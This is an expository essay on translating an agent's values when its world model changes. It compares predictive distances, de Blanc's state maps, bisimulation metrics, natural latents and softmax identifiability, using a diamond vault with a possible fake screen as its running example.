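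- Equivalent theories are committed to the existence of the same things.
- A theory is committed to exactly those things that its "there is" statements are about.
- Equivalent theories can make "there is" statements about different things.

Barrett and Halvorson reject the last claim for this pair, because they think the two theories are about the same things in different languages. LeBrun objects that if a change of vocabulary never changes a theory's commitments, a favourite method of philosophers achieves nothing. They try to avoid believing in holes, for example, by describing cheese as perforated. Jill North holds that the theories contain the same information but that one may describe reality more directly, so they are not fully equivalent. LeBrun replies that physicists have no evidence favouring points over lines, and that philosophers should defer to scientific practice about how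 far evidence can decide between theories. He rejects the second claim, and suggests distinguishing the picture of the world that a formulation presents from what must exist for the formulation to be true.

LeBrun's argument implies that the natural way to find a world model's ontology, looking at what the members of S describe, can mislead. Two models whose lists of states have nothing in common may not disagree about the world at all.

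If an agent has values, we can also test whether two models are the same theory by translating its utility function along with everything else. Suppose someone wants three lines to meet at a point, and her model changes to one that mentions only points. She loses nothing, because the translated wish has the same expected utility and she would recognise it as her own. The exchange that turns A into B translates "there is a diamond on the pedestal" into "there is a picture of a diamond on the screen". The expected utility is still 0.9, but the diamond's owner would not recognise the translated wish as hers. Anyone who claims that A and B are the same theory would have to persuade her that her wish for a real diamond is confused, which is hard to believe of a wish about an ordinary stone.

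Realists think that at most one of two incompatible theories is true, whether or not anyone can find out which. Few of them worry much about rivals that merely might exist. Philip Kitcher responds, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, adds that it is easy to construct a rival that fits the data we have, but that this doesn't make the rival equally well supported. He also says that sharing every observational consequence is a much stronger relation than fitting the same existing data.

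These replies are less reassuring about the vault than about physics. The convincing scientific examples all come from a few highly mathematical theories, and in physics nobody is trying to make a false theory's predictions come true. But a thief will deliberately put up whatever screen makes the pictures match the owner's expectations, so B is a serious rival by Kitcher's standard.

### The experience machine

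All of this assumes that people care about more than what they experience. The best-known argument that they do is Robert Nozick's, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Inside, you would believe it was all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to do certain things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. If he is right, human values are latent-defined, since a life in the machine and a real life can contain the same experiences and still differ in value.

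Felipe De Brigard challenged this reading in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now choose to leave. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most of them should want to leave. But students who were told nothing about their real life split almost evenly, and a large majority of those told that they were really in prison chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that *status quo bias*, a preference for the situation one is already in, explains much of the reluctance to plug in.

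His result weakens the inference from people's refusals, but it does not come close to showing that experiences are all they value. A person who cared only about experiences would have no reason to leave a pleasant machine for an unknown life, yet about half of the students given no details chose to leave. The vault case also doesn't depend on a claim about everybody. An owner who cares only about the pictures can ignore the difference between A and B, but if even one owner wants the diamond itself, her utility is not continuous in any predictive distance.

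### A scale under the pedestal

If the difference between A and B is real, we can look for more evidence to decide between them. Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, argue that nobody can declare two theories equivalent once and for all. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, lists their premises. What counts as observable depends on the knowledge and technology of the time. Most theories yield predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how an instrument works. Scientists add to these assumptions and sometimes abandon them. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later.

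Suppose the owner puts a scale under the pedestal. It gives a single reading, "heavy" if the diamond is there and "light" if it is not. The screen in model B doesn't affect the reading because it hangs in front of the camera.

| Pictures and scale | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond every day, heavy | 0.9 | 0 |
| Diamond every day, light | 0 | 0.9 |
| Empty pedestal every day, light | 0.1 | 0.1 |

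The total variation distance between A and B is now half the sum of the differences, ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9, up from 0. KL divergence rises from zero to infinity in both directions, because each model assigns probability 0 to a result that has probability 0.9 under the other. With a less reliable scale, which gives the wrong reading 5% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.81 and KL is about 2.4 nats. If the pictures show a diamond, a heavy reading on this scale multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

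Nothing inside A or B has changed. The models were equivalent only relative to the old set of observations, as with the hidden switch and its second coin.

Adding the scale doesn't solve the problem, because A has other rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one natural reply to Laudan and Leplin is that a theory is in doubt as long as it has *some* equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival changes. Let B′ be a model in which the thief was careful and the diamond is always gone. With probability 0.9, he has left a lead weight on the pedestal and a picture of a diamond on the screen. Otherwise the pedestal and the picture are both empty. B′ gives every row of the table the same probability as A, so the two are at distance zero even with the scale. The owner's expected utility under B′ is 0.

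She has still learned something. Suppose she begins with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for B′. If the pictures show a diamond and an accurate scale shows "heavy", this refutes B and raises the probability of A to 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. The remaining doubt comes from her initial odds of 50 to 1 between A and B′, which no further weighing can change. *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice* (Acuña and Dieks, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion: Laudan and Leplin have not refuted underdetermination, but they have shown that science has tools that may eventually overcome it.

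Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can favour one of two theories even if both make the same predictions. In an example that Singh recounts, the theory of continental drift implies both that every region's climate has changed and that old magnetic rocks no longer line up with the Earth's magnetic pole. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, although that claim by itself implies nothing about rocks.

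The owner could use evidence about other vaults in the same way. Suppose inspectors opened 1,000 similar vaults whose cameras showed a diamond, and found a screen in only one. If she takes her vault to be typical, the odds in favour of A are 999 to 1.

A defender of underdetermination can enlarge both models to include the other vaults. The enlarged B agrees with the inspectors about all 1,000 and adds that hers has a screen. It predicts everything the enlarged A does, so the inspections favour A only if her prior already treats the vaults as alike. That assumption is reasonable for vaults in general, but less so if hers contains the most valuable diamond.

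### Acting instead of watching

The owner can also do things and see what happens. Let a *policy* π be a rule for choosing each action on the basis of the observations so far, and let Q_W^π be the observation distribution of model W when the agent follows π. We can then define

d(W, W′) = sup TV(Q_W^π, Q_W′^π), over all policies π.

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no policy's distance exceeds. This d is a pseudometric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because, for any policy, the total variation from W to W″ is at most the sum of the distances from W to W′ and from W′ to W″, and each of those is at most the corresponding supremum.

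Two models can differ in their predictions only when somebody acts. Suppose the camera shows a lamp and the bolt on the vault door. On half of all mornings the lamp is on and the bolt is shut, and on the other half the lamp is off and the bolt is open. In model F, the shut bolt presses a switch that turns on the lamp. In model G, the current that lights the lamp also powers a magnet that holds the bolt shut. Both models assign the same probabilities to what an owner who only watches will see, so the total variation distance between them under that policy is 0.

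Suppose she unscrews the bulb in the evening. Under F, the bolt is still shut the next morning with probability ½. Under G, she has broken the circuit, so the bolt is certainly open. The distance under this policy is ½, although the same camera points at the same things. She also needs to know which model is right before she changes the bulb. For A and B, the policy of opening the door and looking at the pedestal gives a distance of 0.9.

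If d is small, the models agree closely under every plan, including plans nobody has tried, which is what the guarantee for an agent choosing between plans requires. But d can be large even when the agent has almost no chance of telling the models apart. Suppose the door opens only to a six-digit code, the owner has forgotten it, and she gets one attempt. For one of the million possible codes, the distance between A's and B's predictions is 0.9, so d(A, B) = 0.9. If she picks a code at random, the distance is only 0.0000009.

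Some policies would also do too much damage to be worth running. A diamond burns in hot oxygen and a glass copy doesn't, so heating the stone in oxygen would distinguish them very well. This test counts fully toward d, even though no owner who values the diamond would run it.

There are also differences that no policy can reveal. André Kukla suggested that we can construct an equivalent rival to any theory by supposing that the world behaves as the theory predicts when somebody observes it and in some other way when nobody does. In the vault, the diamond would be on the pedestal whenever anyone checked and in the thief's pocket the rest of the time. This model is at distance zero from one in which the diamond always stays on the pedestal, even under the supremum over all policies, but it gives an expected utility of 0 to an owner who wants the diamond to be there throughout.

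The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that rivals like Kukla's are only a version of Descartes's evil deceiver, which threatens every belief equally and so is no special problem for scientific theories. This is a fair point about physics, but a dishonest guard could deceive a diamond's owner in much the same way without supernatural powers, by borrowing the diamond from its vault and returning it before each inspection. Surprise inspections would catch him unless an inspector warned him. If he borrowed it last year and left no trace, nothing the owner does now can reveal it.

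### Preferring the simpler model

Many people's first reaction to model B is that it is needlessly complicated. John Earman thinks that we can't judge how serious underdetermination is until we say which method of reasoning we are using, and he regards some version of Bayesianism as the most promising. In Bayesian terms, the odds between A and B after observing ω are

P(A | ω)/P(B | ω) = P(A)/P(B) × Q_A(ω)/Q_B(ω).

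Because the models are equivalent, the last fraction is always 1, so watching the pictures never changes w. Simplicity could decide between them only through the prior.

A *simplicity prior* gives each model a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose that the description of B is 10 bits longer than that of A because it has to mention the screen. The odds in favour of A are then 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If the owner considers only these two models, w = 1024/1025, and her expected utility is

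0.9 × 1024/1025 + 0 × 1/1025 ≈ 0.899.

This is very close to the 0.9 she would have if she were certain of A. But the 10-bit difference in length depends on the language used to describe the models. Burglars often use screens in front of cameras, so a burglars' manual might have a short word for one. If the models are equally long in that language, the odds are even, w is ½, and her expected utility is 0.45. In a language where B is 10 bits shorter than A, her expected utility is about 0.0009.

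People usually defend simplicity priors with a theorem about programming languages. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. The choice of language therefore has a limited effect on the prior odds, which enough evidence will outweigh. Suppose model E starts 10 bits (about 6.93 nats) ahead of model D, and the world follows D. Each day's picture favours D by 0.000525 nats on average, so E's expected lead is gone after about 13,200 days. No evidence accumulates between A and B, so a 10-bit advantage for either one would be permanent.

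Philosophers also disagree about whether simplicity is a reason to believe a theory or only a reason to use it. Johannesson notes that one can argue that virtues like simplicity do not justify belief. For Quine, following the evidence consists in revising our beliefs by pragmatic considerations, including simplicity. The owner might well accept Quine's view and count the extra screen against B, but she would still need to know how many bits the penalty should be and which language to measure them in.

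The inspectors' count of one screen in 1,000 vaults gave odds of 999 to 1, almost the same as the 10 bits, but the two priors have very different sources. If the inspectors had found 300 screens, the owner would have had to lower w, whereas the 10 bits would be the same even if burglary were common in the city.

A strict preference for short descriptions may not favour A. If the owner chose her world model only for its brevity and predictions, she would probably end up with the predictive state representation, which needs neither a screen nor a diamond and leaves her utility function undefined. For a simplicity prior to favour A, she first has to restrict it to models that include a pedestal and a fact about what is on it.

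## Can a distance be built that takes hidden structure into account?

Predictive distances compare two models by their predictions. A designer could also compare their hidden states, by looking for a translation between them and measuring how badly it fits. De Blanc proposed such a translation to adapt an agent's goal during an ontological crisis. Planning researchers have developed a related distance that comes with a guarantee about values.

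### De Blanc's maps

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor symbol. A model with n states has an n × n matrix Tˣ for each action x, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state, and an output matrix A, whose columns give the probabilities of the sensor symbols in each state. (This matrix is unrelated to model A of the vault.) Subscript 0 marks the agent's old model, which has a utility function U on its states, and subscript 1 marks the new model, which has no utility function.

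The translation is a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility under that distribution. De Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. Besides his requirement about nearly isomorphic models, he asks that φ depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states, and that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic.

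To get a map as close to an isomorphism as possible, he requires that each model be able to do the other's work. Suppose we want to know what action x does in the new model, but we have only the old model's transitions. We can translate the current state with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This should come close to what T₁ˣ gives, and the same should hold with the models swapped. The translated states should also produce the right sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch with KL divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices, and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

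Σ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over the actions x. The output terms here follow his description in words, because the printed formula has extra factors that don't fit the dimensions of the matrices.

De Blanc tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. He used hill climbing, which keeps making small changes that lower the objective until none helps. This led to several local optima, and the table shows the best result of ten runs from random starting points.

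| New location | Old location under φ | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. Translating either end location to the other model and back nearly recovers it. De Blanc says this of states in general, but the middle of the five locations comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. His matrices also predict poorly from the middle. If the agent steps left from there, the route through the old model puts it at the left end with probability 0.51 and at the correct location with probability 0.35.

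The translation preserves the goal because the goal concerns a place that the sensor can detect. If the goal had been to stand one step from the right end, the translated utility would have been 1 at location 4 and about ½ at location 3. That is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on where hill climbing happened to stop. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

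### Two coins again

De Blanc minimises the objective to find a map, but we can also use its minimum to measure how different two models are. This measure isn't a metric, because it is made of KL divergences, but it can be nonzero even when every predictive distance is zero.

Suppose the old model is the fair coin whose hidden state alternates between p and q, and the new model is the fair coin with a single state. There are no actions, so each model has one transition matrix. The map φ sends the single state to p with some probability a and to q with probability 1 − a, while φ⁻¹ must send both p and q to the single state. Every state gives heads with probability ½, so the output terms are zero. The term for the new model's transitions is also zero, because a model with one state can only stay in it.

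That leaves the old model's transitions. In the old model, q always follows p. The route through the single-state model loses track of the starting state, so it gives q a probability of only 1 − a. Likewise, it gives p a probability of a after q, where the old model gives 1. The objective is therefore

−ln(1 − a) − ln a,

which is smallest at a = ½, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.386.

The translated utility is less satisfactory. If p is worth 1 and q is worth 0, the new model's single state is always worth ½. Suppose p means that the diamond is in the vault. The owner's translated utility still has the right long-run average, but it gives every day the same value, whether or not the diamond is there. It is hard to see what else a translation could do, since the new model has no variable for the diamond's location.

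The objective is positive because the hidden state alternates. If the state were instead p or q at random each day, with heads still at ½ in both, the map with a = ½ would reproduce all of the old model's probabilities, and the objective would be zero. The models would still have different numbers of states, though, and the owner's utility would again become a constant ½.

The objective also leaves out the probabilities of the starting states, which de Blanc's models don't include. Models A and C of the vault differ only in these probabilities, so the distance between them is zero. If a designer added a KL term for the starting probabilities in each direction, the distance would be about 0.001. But the objective would still give each state's column equal weight, however rarely the model visits that state. For example, the objective is infinite when A is compared with a model whose only state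 always shows a diamond, because no translation into the one-state model can produce an empty pedestal. It would still be infinite if A gave the empty pedestal a probability of one in a billion.

### The fake inherits the value

Models A and B have identical tables when written as two-state HMMs, so they are isomorphic and the objective reaches zero. It does so for only one pair of maps, which sends B's "screen on" to A's "diamond present" and B's "screen off" to A's "diamond absent".

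The owner gives "diamond present" a utility of 1, so "screen on" also gets a utility of 1. An agent that started with A and switched to B would assign its new model an expected utility of 0.9, and it would give an empty vault a utility of 1 as long as the screen stayed on. Any procedure that meets de Blanc's two requirements has to match the screen with the diamond: names must make no difference, and isomorphic models must be matched by an isomorphism. The problem therefore doesn't come from using hill climbing or KL divergence.

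The same problem arises with four states instead of two. Suppose both models use the same four states, which record whether the diamond is there and whether the screen is on. The camera shows a diamond in three of them, and shows an empty pedestal only if the diamond is gone and the screen is off. No state ever changes. The three states that look alike can be exchanged, so there are six isomorphisms from this model to itself, and all of them make the objective zero. Four of the six match the state with the screen on and no diamond to a state with a diamond, and so give it a utility of 1. An agent that replaced its model with an exact copy could therefore come to value the fake, depending on where the search started.

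Adding the starting probabilities breaks the tie but selects the wrong map. Under A, the probability is 0.9 that the diamond is present and there is no screen, while under B it is 0.9 that the diamond is gone and there is a screen. Matching these probabilities maps B's most common state to A's, so the diamond's value is again transferred to the screen. The correct translation here maps every state to itself, and it is correct only because of what the states are called.

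The tables describe how the states behave but don't determine what they refer to. De Blanc's method has two fixed points, the agent's sensors and its motors, which are the same in both models. That is why it got the ends of the corridor right. If the agent could open the door or read a scale, the method would also distinguish the diamond from the screen, but then a predictive distance could too.

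### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers faced a similar problem in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but not its intrinsic qualities. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only the structure of that world would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's and Newman's sense, if we can pair off their members so that members related in one system correspond to members related in the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom are acquainted. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted. According to Russell, all we know about the external world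 is that some relation gives it a certain structure W. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can be organised to have the structure W if it has the right number of members. So if we know only that such a relation exists, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

Russell's defenders might answer that R has to be a real relation, not just an arbitrary list of pairs. Newman found this requirement too weak, because a relation that looks like an arbitrary list can still meet it. If we name four objects a, α, β and γ, the relation that links a to each of the others and links no other pair is also the relation of having names from different alphabets. This relation is trivial, but to exclude it Russell would need to know which relations are important, and he had said that we know nothing about them beyond their structure. Newman concluded that we must know at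 least one relation directly, such as two events being causally next to each other.

Later philosophers put the point in terms of *Ramsey sentences*. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces each term for something unobservable with "there is something that". Model A's Ramsey sentence includes the claim that there is some condition that holds exactly when the camera shows a diamond. This is true whether the condition is the diamond's presence or the screen being on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded in 1985 that a theory reduced to its Ramsey sentence keeps only its observable consequences and a claim about the number of things. On that view, comparing the structure of two models would add almost nothing to comparing their predictions.

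The two coins show that this is too strong for world models, since the objective separated them by 1.386 even though they predict the same tosses. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Newman that help explain why. On one reading, we know only that some relations satisfy our theory, which is the trivial claim about numbers. On the other, we know a particular structure up to isomorphism, that is, how the objects are related but not which objects they are. De Blanc's method fits the second reading because it compares two given sets of tables. It can detect that one model alternates and another doesn't, but not which real thing each state stands for.

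Of the several replies to Newman, the most useful here concerns *mixed predicates*, which apply to both observable and unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "extended". Pierre Cruse, as well as Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, argue that a structuralist may keep such words with their ordinary meanings instead of replacing them. If A's description keeps the word "hard", then whatever makes the camera show a diamond has to be hard, which excludes a picture on a screen. Demopoulos doubts that this successfully defends structuralism. A designer can still use the idea, since it amounts to labelling some of the states, but the labels have to come from somebody who already knows what in the new model is hard.

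### Bisimulation metrics

Computer scientists who work on planning also need to compare hidden states, though usually for a humbler purpose. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a planning problem like a POMDP, except that the agent can see the current state. Large MDPs take too long to solve, so researchers merge bisimilar states, by the same rule as for HMMs except that rewards take the place of symbols and the rule must hold for every action. But an error in the ninth decimal place of one probability is enough to break this rule. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the rule with a distance:

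d(s, s′) = max [ c_R |r(s, x) − r(s′, x)| + c_T W_d(P(s, x), P(s′, x)) ], over all actions x.

Here r(s, x) is the reward for action x in state s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(s, x) is the distribution of the next state. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) lists several other names for it. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to at most 1.

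The formula is recursive because W_d uses d as its ground cost. Two states are close if they have similar immediate rewards and lead to states that are close. We can calculate d by setting it to zero for every pair of states, putting that estimate into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeating. The estimates never decrease, and after k rounds they are within c_T^k of d, so with c_T = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to get within 0.01. The distance d between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

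Ferns and colleagues also proved a guarantee about values. Let V(s) be the best total reward an agent can expect from state s, when each further day into the future multiplies a reward by γ. If c_T is at least γ, then

c_R |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

A natural choice of weights is c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the diamond earns a reward of 1 each day until somebody steals it. The risk of theft is 1% per day in one vault and 2% in another. The state "diamond present" is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.17 in the safer vault and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 8.47 in the other. The recursive formula gives a distance of 0.070 between these two states, which is exactly 0.1 times the difference in value.

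The distance was tested on a grid of 25 cells by merging cells closer than some threshold and comparing the optimal values before and after. The actual errors stayed below the theoretical bounds. A version based on total variation took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. But when γ was high, this version switched abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything as the threshold rose.

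### Labelling states by what they emit

Ferns and colleagues note that a distance between states can be extended to a distance between whole models. For two HMMs, we can pool their states, calculate d between every pair of states, and take the Wasserstein distance between the two starting distributions, with d as the ground distance. If the only labels on states are the symbols they emit, we can replace the difference in rewards with the total variation distance between the states' symbol distributions.

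This distance can separate models that every predictive distance treats as identical. In the vault example with the lens cap on for Monday and Tuesday, a thief comes with probability ½, on Sunday night in one model and on Tuesday night in the other. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 and both videos end after Wednesday, a Wednesday state that shows a diamond is 0.1 away from one that shows an empty pedestal. On Tuesday, the state in the Sunday model already determines which of these will follow, while in the Tuesday model both are still equally likely, so the two models' states are 0.9 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.045 apart. On Monday they are 0.9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.04 apart, which is also the distance between the models.

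A distance can depend on more than predictions. But this one depends on when the outcome is settled, which isn't the same as what the owner cares about. It merges the two states of the alternating coin because both emit heads with probability ½ today and on every later day. This puts the two fair coins at distance zero, whereas de Blanc's objective put them 1.386 apart. Models A and B are also at distance zero, because "diamond present" and "screen on" always emit the same picture.

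### Labelling states by what they are worth

If we label the states with rewards, as Ferns and colleagues do, the coin's states come apart. Give p a reward of 1 per day and q a reward of 0, and keep the weights at 0.1 and 0.9. Today's rewards differ by 1, and tomorrow each state will have turned into the other, so

d(p, q) = 0.1 + 0.9 d(p, q),

which gives d(p, q) = 1, the largest distance possible.

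The guarantee puts an upper limit on the difference in value, but that limit can be much larger than the actual difference. Starting in p instead of q brings the rewards forward by one day, which changes the value by 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives 0.053, far below the distance of 1. The distance is larger because the metric adds up the daily differences without letting a gain on one day cancel a loss on the next.

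In the vault, suppose "diamond present" is worth 1 per day to the owner and the other three states are worth 0. Then "diamond present" and "screen on" are at distance 1, and "diamond absent" and "screen off" are at distance 0. Each model starts with probability 0.9 on its state in the first pair and 0.1 on its state in the second, so the distance between A and B is 0.9, which equals the difference in the owner's expected utility.

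This is the number we wanted, but we got it by entering a reward of 0 for the screen. If de Blanc's method had supplied the rewards, "screen on" would have earned 1 per day and the distance would have been 0. Needing the rewards as input is fine for the metric's original purpose, simplifying planning problems, because the rewards are already known there. After an ontological crisis, though, we don't know the rewards in the new model. A bisimulation metric can measure how far two models differ in value once both have values, so it could check a proposed translation, but it can't produce one.

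### Natural latents

Another approach is to ask which hidden variables any good model of the same observations would have to contain. Wentworth and Lorell call their two agents, who predict alike but may use different latents, Alice and Bob. Their answer uses two observables, X₁ and X₂, and two conditions:

- A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once we know its value. It then explains everything that they have in common.
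- A latent is *redundant* if each observable is enough on its own to determine its value.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. You can estimate it very precisely from any small region of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about that of a distant region. The bias of a die is another example if X₁ is one batch of 500 rolls and X₂ is another, since both give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

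Their main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is redundant, it equals both some function f₁(X₁) and some function f₂(X₂). Once we know the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two functions are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Alice's latent is therefore constant once the value of Bob's is known, which means Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any mediator Bob could choose as his latent. He could choose X₁ or X₂, since each is a mediator, so each observable must determine Alice's latent, which makes it redundant.

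If both latents are natural, each determines the other. The theorem also allows for small failures of the two conditions. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 tosses. The two majorities nearly always agree, except when the bias is close to ½. Once we know the second batch, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain on average. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

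The conditions give a sensible answer for the two fair coins. No toss reveals whether the coin is in p or q, so the alternating state is not redundant, and Alice has no guarantee that Bob's model contains it. Bob's model lacks that state if he uses the single-state coin.

In the vault, let X₁ and X₂ be the pictures from the first two days. A's variable "diamond present" is natural because either picture reveals its value, and once we know that value, both pictures are certain and therefore independent. B's variable "screen on" is natural for the same reasons. The two variables therefore determine each other. "Diamond present" is true exactly when "screen on" is, so an agent that believes B can work out the value of A's variable from B's.

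The theorem matches variables by how they explain the observations, so it matches the diamond in A with the screen in B. The information carries over perfectly, but the owner's utility should not be transferred from the diamond to the screen. B also has a fact about whether the diamond is there, but that fact is the same in all of B's histories, so it doesn't explain why the pictures match.

More observables would exclude some impostors. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and name those. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have mostly narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing it. People learn the word "diamond" from stones they can see, weigh and scratch things with, and few other things pass all those tests. But if the only observables are a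 picture and the scale's reading, model B′, with its lead weight and screen, still makes the same predictions as A, and its natural latent is the thief's whole arrangement.

### When the agents only nearly agree

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, but two people, or a person and a machine, will at best make similar ones. In comments on their paper, Wentworth and Lorell accept that the result does not always hold when agreement is only approximate, though they say a version based on program length still holds.

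An earlier essay, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives the counterexample. A channel takes in a random string of a million bits and outputs another. Alice is nearly sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly sure that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Only about 50 bits of evidence would turn either opinion into the other, so the KL divergence is about 50 bits in both directions. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is empty because for him the input and output have nothing in common.

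One can reply that Alice and Bob are far from agreeing, since the total variation distance between their predictions is almost 1 and a single use of the channel would almost certainly show which model is right. But a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee similar latents either. Suppose that in both models the input and output are all zeros with probability 0.999. Otherwise the input is a random million-bit string, and the output is a copy of it in one model and independent of it in the other. The total variation distance is then at most 0.001, but the natural latent carries about 1,000 bits on average in the first model and about a hundredth of a bit in the second.

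The essay gives a partial solution, in which an agent builds a latent by randomly redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the latents Alice and Bob build this way still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of a latent implies about the observables. The essay also proves a general bound for such latents, though the bound weakens as the number of observables grows. One commenter questions whether stability is desirable, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how its readers divide up a whole subject.

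*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to relate the variables inside a neural network to those in a human's model, and lists the pointers problem among their uses. This approach is most promising for things like temperature, which leave traces in many places. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper says that people often care about things their usual sensors don't come close to determining. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a better model of their observations will contain such things.

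## Do trained neural networks that predict alike also represent alike?

A trained neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called *representations*, and computes its predictions from them. Researchers can read these numbers to check whether two networks that make similar predictions also have similar representations. They have studied this question with experiments and, for the last step of the computation, with theorems as well.

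### Networks with a softmax output

Most language models and many image classifiers calculate their output probabilities with the same formula:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The *embedding* f(x) is the network's final representation of the text, a vector of M numbers. Each token has a vector of the same length, the *unembedding* g(y). The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's *logit*, and the formula, called a *softmax*, turns logits into probabilities.

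Some changes to the vectors don't affect any prediction. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and every unembedding by the inverse of its transpose, all the logits stay the same. If we add one fixed vector to every unembedding, all the logits for a given input shift equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. *Linear identifiability* is the theorem that no other change leaves every prediction the same if the model is *diverse*, meaning that the differences between embeddings span M dimensions and so do the differences between unembeddings.

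The proof is short. Choose a reference output y₀. The formula gives

ln(p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Two models that make the same predictions agree on the left-hand side, so they also agree on the right-hand side. Pick M outputs for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ be the matrix for the same outputs in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

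f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The same matrix converts one model's embeddings into the other's for every input.

This result is much stronger than anything available for hidden Markov models in general, but its proof shows how little it covers. The proof recovers f(x) from the output probabilities alone, so in a diverse model the final representation contains no information beyond the predictions for the next output. For example, if a network predicts tosses of the fair coin whose hidden state alternates, an earlier layer might track that state, but the last layer can't represent it, because both states give the same odds for the next toss.

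### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained networks practically never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that it doesn't when closeness is measured by KL divergence. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their predictions and still have embeddings that are far from being linear functions of each other.

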